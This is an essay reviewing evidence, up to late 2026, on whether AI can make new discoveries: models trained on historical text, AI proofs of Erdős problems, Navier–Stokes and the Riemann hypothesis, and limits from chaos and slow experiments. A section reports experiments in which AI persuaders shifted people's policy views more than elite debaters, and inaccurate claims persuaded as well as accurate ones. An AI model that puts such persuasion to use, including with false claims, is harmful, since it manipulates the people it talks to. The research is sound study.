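Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test of whether a model can go beyond its training text. In his February 2026 version, researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for known scientific breakthroughs in general. It lets the system ask for experiments, but only ones that would have been possible at the time.

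The choice of date matters because Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun would bend starlight. A complete library from 1911 would already contain the leap that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. Deriving the rest of general relativity from it would be a remarkable feat of mathematics, but a test of the leap itself would need a library that ends before 1907.

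Several groups have trained models on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on books and documents published up to 1913. The largest of these models is talkie, which was trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The scores below are Luo and colleagues' results on the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

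| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Words or word fragments in the text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scored 51.6 per cent. Some of the questions may assume later knowledge, but models at this level have no realistic chance of deriving general relativity. Their failure to do so would not be evidence about stronger systems.

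Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to an actual attempt to test whether a model can go beyond the human work it learned from. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was given evidence from experiments on radioactive decay, the light from hot objects and the photoelectric effect, then trained with reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for the results. Hla had already picked out the experiments that mattered, which was much of the difficulty for physicists at the time. He also trained *GPT-1905*, whose training text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

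Talkie has learned a little beyond its training text, which ends about sixty years before the programming language Python appeared. Levine and colleagues gave it a few examples of Python programs. In one case, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it correctly wrote the decoding function by changing a single plus sign to a minus. Every correct program from such models was either one line long or a small change to an example, although performance improved slowly as the models got larger.

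Better historical models will be hard to build. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion words and word fragments, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but errors in scanned text waste much of the training. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw scans achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

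Later knowledge can also leak in. Talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany because documents with wrong dates or modern notes slipped through the filter. Its developers also used Claude, a modern model, to judge its replies, which made its behaviour more modern. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built TypewriterLM's training replies almost entirely from words in the historical passage. In an Einstein test, a single modern footnote about curved space could spoil the result.

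Testing a modern model on disguised discoveries avoids the shortage of old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark results as puzzles without their technical terms. However, a disguise can easily fail, as it did when the 20-billion-parameter model recognised the relativity formula.

If a clean model derived a theory whose central concept was missing from its training text, the abstraction barrier would be false for that concept. A failure would show less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to derive such a theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a different test as the strongest. Researchers choose an unsolved problem, record in advance what the system knows and how much people will help it, and then check its answer by experiment or formal proof. No solution can have leaked into the training data, because none exists yet.

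## How AI systems have made new discoveries

By late 2026, AI systems had settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. These results let us test the generate-and-prune model on real discoveries. A system might succeed by trying more candidates than people have time for, by judging better which candidates to pursue, or by forming a new concept that changes the search space. Wolf and Zahavy doubt that AI can form such concepts.

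The public record of AI discoveries is uneven because companies announce successes and rarely report failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that companies often keep their costs private, that outsiders cannot tell how much people guided the work, and that the training data may already have contained part of the solution. Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that different models seldom attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

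### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) closely follows the generate-and-prune model. People choose a problem, write code that scores solutions, and supply a simple program as the starting solution. A language model then proposes changes to the best programs so far.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. A program can apply the new method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices, and for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices this takes about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improvements to circuits in production chips.

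Novikov's team tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. A run needed thousands of proposals from the language model, but the team did not report what it cost.

AlphaEvolve's discoveries come mostly from broader search, since a program written by people scores the candidates it generates. The quality of the generator still mattered. Results got worse when the team used only a small language model, or when the system stopped building on its earlier attempts. AlphaEvolve improved on the work of every specialist in matrix multiplication since Strassen, but it searched a space that specialists had already defined.

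### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

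The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the number of points must grow about 10⁷¹-fold for the number of pairs per point to grow tenfold, but the conjecture is still false because δ does not shrink as n grows.

According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. It produced the argument in a single run, and people later used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to improve the write-up. The announcement gives no cost in dollars. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, and nine of them published a shorter version with their own assessments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues,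 2026).

In outline, the construction works like this:

1. Write each point as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are 1 apart if their difference has absolute value 1, meaning that it lies at distance 1 from zero.
2. Some prime numbers split into two factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1.
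3. Each further prime that splits offers another choice of factor, so t primes give roughly 2ᵗ numbers of absolute value 1. Erdős's grid gains its unit distances by using more and more primes.
4. The AI proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to larger and larger number systems, called number fields. A single prime splits into more factors as the field grows, so the choices multiply without any new primes.
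5. A theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s guarantees that suitable fields exist.

Number theorists already knew all the main tools. The new step was to apply them, with larger and larger fields, to a question about points in the plane.

### Whether the disproof took insight

Bloom lists four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to find this argument: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, think it worthwhile to generalise Erdős's construction to other number fields, and know the relevant theory well. If one in ten able mathematicians met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a wide command of technical methods, both of which allow a broader search.

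The search was harder than this suggests, because a partly correct approach showed little improvement over the known result. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more points from it. Every field then gives the same bound Erdős found, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from a family of fields and failed. He had thought of using fields of increasing size, but they seemed daunting and such attempts often come to nothing.

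The number theorist Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and saw some judgement in it. The model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and moved quickly through many ideas until it found the crucial one, which it pursued methodically. He concludes that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. For insights that take many steps, a system most needs the ability to recognise a good idea before the proof is finished, so that it can discard the others.

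Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how difficult a proof is to find. Suppose the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof is k bits long, and the expert then needs time t to finish. The difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For the unit-distance problem, his hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard construction, and to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He thinks these hints are fairly short in total, even if surprising ones are counted as more bits.

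On this measure, 10,000 agents, each following a different set of hints, could cover about 13 bits. Ten more bits would take about a thousand times as many agents, so broader search can replace short hints but not long ones. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He expected the relief to be brief, and he bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

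In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood says she believes that its nine authors and people like them would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. If she is right, the model did better than every individual who had tried, and about as well as a small group of experts would have done if asked to find a counterexample. She also warns that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

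A later run suggests that a less advanced model could find the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward through 15 rounds, and its developers report that it independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof. However, the developers already knew that the conjecture was false, and if their prompt asked for a counterexample, it gave the system the first of Gowers's hints.

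### A fixed list of open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to remove most of the weaknesses in Tao's list. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures from 652 unsolved problems. A person's solution to any of them had to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. AI systems had already solved other Erdős problems, but many of those were obscure and were solved with small changes to familiar methods.

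Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no human help or internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

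The whole Astra run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, which raised the number of solved conjectures to five. The total cost was more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
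| 74 | Colouring infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast networks can grow while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of 172 failures in a row would be about 3 per cent, so the average chance of success was probably below 2 per cent. More attempts did help with problems 1, 548 and 571, where Astra sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For most of the list, a few more attempts at the same price would probably achieve nothing, and progress would need a better generator or a much larger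 budget.

Three of the five results are proofs, which makes Gowers's reason for relief look weaker. For problem 126, Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n for a set of n numbers, and Erdős later asked for any bound that grows faster. Astra found three proofs of much stronger bounds, the best of which grows as fast as the square root of n. Its proof of problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, counts the same collection of orderings in two ways. The proof is short enough to summarise in a paragraph, and Bloom calls it surprisingly elegant. Broad search could still have produced a short proof that people missed for six decades, but Astra's three separate arguments for problem 126 are more than a single lucky find.

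Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult, and that people will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research. Nobody can yet say whether it contains a new concept. The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model might find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. But people supplied all 68 questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom observe that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

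### The forced Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The left side is the fluid's acceleration. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would count as a solution. In versions A and B, an unforced flow always stays smooth, while in C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

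The hard part of the forced versions is keeping the force smooth. A mathematician can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and solve for the force that would produce it. But the force usually becomes infinite too, or loses its smoothness, neither of which is allowed. The flow has to be designed so that the enormous terms it produces in the equation cancel almost exactly and leave a smooth force.

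Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to attempt this. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they stack an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", and the combined flow breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one. The remaining task was to build a cascade whose total force stayed smooth.

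OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of versions C and D on 8 September. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The company describes the work as follows:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
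2. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others, and added some easier problems.
3. Nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the unforced Euler equations after about 50 hours.
4. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
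5. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 agent-years, though the actual total may be lower because the group may not have been at full size throughout. The agents produced about 130 billion words and word fragments on this problem and sent one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. For comparison, $5 million would employ about 33 mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each.

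The people involved did a good deal of the selection, deciding when to abandon other problems, which result to build on and which ideas to share between groups. Even so, the agents did in four days what the field had not managed since Jean Leray's work in 1934, although very few mathematicians had pursued the forced route for more than a few years. One hundred agent-years on one problem is also far below Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence, which is hundreds of thousands of years of expert work across virtually any field.

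### Credit and checking

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released their own results. They had spent about a year extending the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the help of language models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster called one of their hurried papers "AI slop".

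Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with its models, but said he did not know. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release, and says nobody used specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models. It acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used quite different methods from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

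The dispute affects what the result shows about AI. A rumour that the problem had been solved is a hint, since it gives a company reason to think a large effort may succeed. The method came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, calls them the heroes of the story. So the Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence that AI can search broadly and judge well within an existing approach than that it can come up with a new concept. The Euler proof may be stronger evidence of originality, because it removed the outside force and took less than one agent-year.

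OpenAI has published the 165-page proof and its Lean version, so anyone can run the check (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). Lean confirms that the steps are valid, but people still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the Clay problem. The Clay institute will consider a prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians (NDTV Profit, *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*). OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

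The proof for a fluid under an external force did not settle whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. On 20 November, about ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the argument depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released, so this claim had less support than OpenAI's at that point.

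### Proofs that nobody has absorbed

Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's systems have also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with Lean proofs. If one expert needed a week for each manuscript, reading 500 would take almost ten years. The number is good evidence of productivity, but only people who work in each field can judge how many of the results matter.

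Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts.

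Independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library have said they are fully confident in the proof (Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*). James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident.

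This proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be the best candidate so far for a new concept. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, the new idea is somewhere in the proof's 17 million lines, but it is unclear whether it came from Alpöge, Claude or earlier work. The proof may instead combine known methods at a length no person would attempt.

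The result does not clearly exceed what the best individual could do either. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, one person proved the same theorem at about the same time, and Claude's advantage was speed.

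### Research without a cheap verifier

In nearly all these cases, checking the answer was far easier than finding it. A program scored AlphaEvolve's solutions, and Lean checked most of the later proofs. People had to check the unit-distance proof, but it was short and used familiar tools. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians OpenAI asked to check it, soon convinced himself that it was right. AI's success in mathematics may therefore not carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check.

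A project called First Proof used human referees, rather than a machine check, to judge proofs written by AI. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, and thirty referees graded 39 proofs from four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. This shows that AI can write proofs that satisfy experts, although people had already solved these problems.

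An agent doing AI research can test its code by running it, but it has no program to test whether a finding is worth reporting.

In laboratory sciences, discoveries also have to be tested with slow experiments, and it can be as hard to decide who deserves credit as it was for Navier–Stokes. Suppose biologists who had studied an enzyme for years shared their findings with a model, and the model then proposed what the enzyme does. Experiments could show whether the proposal was right, but judging how much of the idea was new would require a full record of what the biologists had told the model.

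## Whether greater intelligence achieves more in the world

Someone testing a drug has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, however intelligent they are. If most problems outside mathematics are like this, AI could become far more intelligent than any person and achieve little more as a result. This would limit what AI achieves rather than how well it thinks, but the distinction would matter little to anyone hoping for a cure.

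### Predicting a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E. If the instruments leave an initial error of e, the forecast is useful for this long:

days = log₂(E / e)

If e is one thousandth of E, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in the instruments would add another ten days.

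| Initial error, as a share of E | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10 days |
| One millionth | 20 days |
| One billionth | 30 days |
| One trillionth | 40 days |

Jeffrey Heninger argued in essays for AI Impacts in 2023 that even a superintelligence could not escape this growth of small errors, because thinking cannot recover details that the instruments never recorded. In one of his examples, a game of pinball, if each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position fivefold, an error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 centimetres in twelve bounces, nearly the width of the ball.

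The calculation assumes that the forecaster makes perfect use of the measurements. People don't, so better reasoning can still help. If flaws in their equations have the same effect as an initial error eight times larger, removing those flaws adds three days to the forecast, and after that only better instruments would help.

Chaos also rules out only some predictions. It prevents us from forecasting the temperature in Paris on a particular day two years from now, but not from predicting that July will be warmer than January. And a system that can act may not need to predict far ahead. A cyclist keeps a wobbling bicycle upright with constant small corrections, without being able to predict its path for a whole minute. A machine that reacted faster could control some things it could not predict. Heninger's argument is therefore strongest for particular events in the distant future that the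 machine cannot influence.

### Waiting for experiments

Imagine a ten-year research project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take a year, so infinitely fast thought would speed it up only tenfold. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of the time and a machine thinks s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

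speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes a fixed number of experiments, but better thinking could make some of them unnecessary. If a system chose its hypotheses so well that it needed only a fifth of the experiments, the remaining year would shrink to about ten weeks and the speed-up would rise to 50. Genewein and colleagues expect better hypotheses to help in this way. They also point out that purely digital research involves waiting, since AI researchers have to run larger and larger computing experiments.

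Other experiments are slow because mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. The cars improved through a cycle much like AlphaZero's, in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. This took AlphaZero a few hours, but it took the cars more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing on real roads. Progress in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand those quickly.

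Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker and the same land. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much more could be achieved with extra intelligence and everything else unchanged. He called the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns are low when something else is scarce, such as data, time for experiments or permission from a regulator. For example, a physicist who lacks data from a larger particle accelerator may gain little from being cleverer.

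Amodei still expected large gains, because an intelligent system can work on the obstacles, for example by inventing faster laboratory methods. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. That is also the limit for a project that is 90 per cent thinking. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in optimistic forecasts, but even his forecast is far below the speed-up in thinking alone.

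### When ideas get harder to find

Research may also need more thought for each new result. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that output per researcher typically falls as a field matures. One of their cases was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. According to Genewein and colleagues, Bloom's team estimated that maintaining this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

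Thorstad uses this finding to argue against the idea that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate. If each advance in AI is harder than the one before, a system that is better at research may only keep up with the rising difficulty. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains on tasks such as chess. However, whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them, as it does with chess ratings.

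DeepMind replies that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. People need years of training, whereas a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase at the same cost takes about fifteen months. Genewein and colleagues accept that this increases only the amount of thinking, so the copies could still have to wait for experiments.

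Ord discusses an equation from economics that includes both effects:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The exponent β is above zero, and is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

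Let A be the efficiency of AI programs, and suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers is then computing power multiplied by A, because the same machines can run more copies of a more efficient program. If computing power is fixed, A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and A grows faster than exponentially. If β is instead 1.1, the exponent is 0.7 and A grows more slowly than exponentially.

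Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero. Thorstad would need β to be at least as large as λ to rule out accelerating growth in this model. Even then, efficiency would keep rising, so diminishing returns could delay AI's progress beyond human level without preventing it. The model also counts only gains in how efficiently copies of the same mind can be run, and leaves out any improvement in how well each copy thinks.

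### Minds and circumstances

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that what people achieve depends more on their circumstances than on their minds. A person with Einstein's brain who grew up before writing existed would not have discovered relativity. Chollet observed that most people with extremely high IQs accomplish nothing remarkable, while the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored a good but unexceptional 126. He concluded that civilisation does most of the problem-solving, so making one mind much more intelligent would change little.

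Comparisons among people are a weak test of whether greater intelligence achieves more, because human minds differ so little from one another. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human household shares much of a child's environment but never learns to read, so a large enough difference between minds can outweigh shared circumstances. Studies of mathematically gifted children found that the highest scorers went on to achieve more, even within the top one per cent. An AI system would also start with most of civilisation's written knowledge, and thousands of copies could work together as an organisation. Chollet's argument applies best to a single brilliant machine with no money, laboratory or colleagues.

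Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but they have technology that can alter the climate. On this view, AI is another technology that makes people more powerful, and it is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it. They make an exception for chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence is therefore largely about how many real-world tasks resemble chess.

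### A forecast about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few tasks to resemble chess. They predict, for example, that AI will be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people already perform close to the best possible level.

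Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they were unsure how much allowance their forecast should make for minor human weaknesses. People are often badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80 per cent likely do not happen 80 per cent of the time. They also lose patience in long conversations. An AI that outperformed people only by being more patient might therefore not count against the forecast.

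### Persuasion

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions released the most direct test of persuasion so far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The first three followed the same procedure:

1. A participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100.
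2. Software paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. It did not tell them whether their partner was human.
3. They exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the position again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the unrelated chat.

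| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average.

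Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best people in the study. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's advantage therefore came mainly from speed and volume.

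In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. AI's advantage over humans was much larger here than in the political conversations, although the sums were tiny.

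The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a friend or a salesperson talking in person might do better than the human persuaders did.

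The experiments do not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and they had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A stricter test would have to ask people to do something they would clearly regret, which is hard to do ethically. But the results weaken their reasoning, because if skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, a machine could not have moved opinions one and a half times as far as they did.

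### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one built by the company FutureSearch. When asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the forecaster sent three helper agents to read websites and gave a probability of 7 per cent after five minutes.

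AI forecasters improved faster than expected in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet had come 33rd out of more than 1,100 entrants the previous season.

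First place shows that an AI can compete with the best individuals, but not that it is far ahead of them. People came third and fourth, so the gap may have been small, and a forecaster can be lucky over one season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict contests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on its test ForecastBench from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

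The tournament also did not match AI against the teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by teams of superforecasters, says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited the leading AI developers to a proper contest and received no response. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt its new rivals, but such a contest would provide better evidence than the Cup did.

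Some AI forecasts may also draw on human judgement. On some ForecastBench questions, a system can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions from 527 entries in the test and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. A market price combines the views of many people, so matching it is impressive only if the system worked independently.

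AI may be weaker on questions that matter more for decisions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Specialists consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions.

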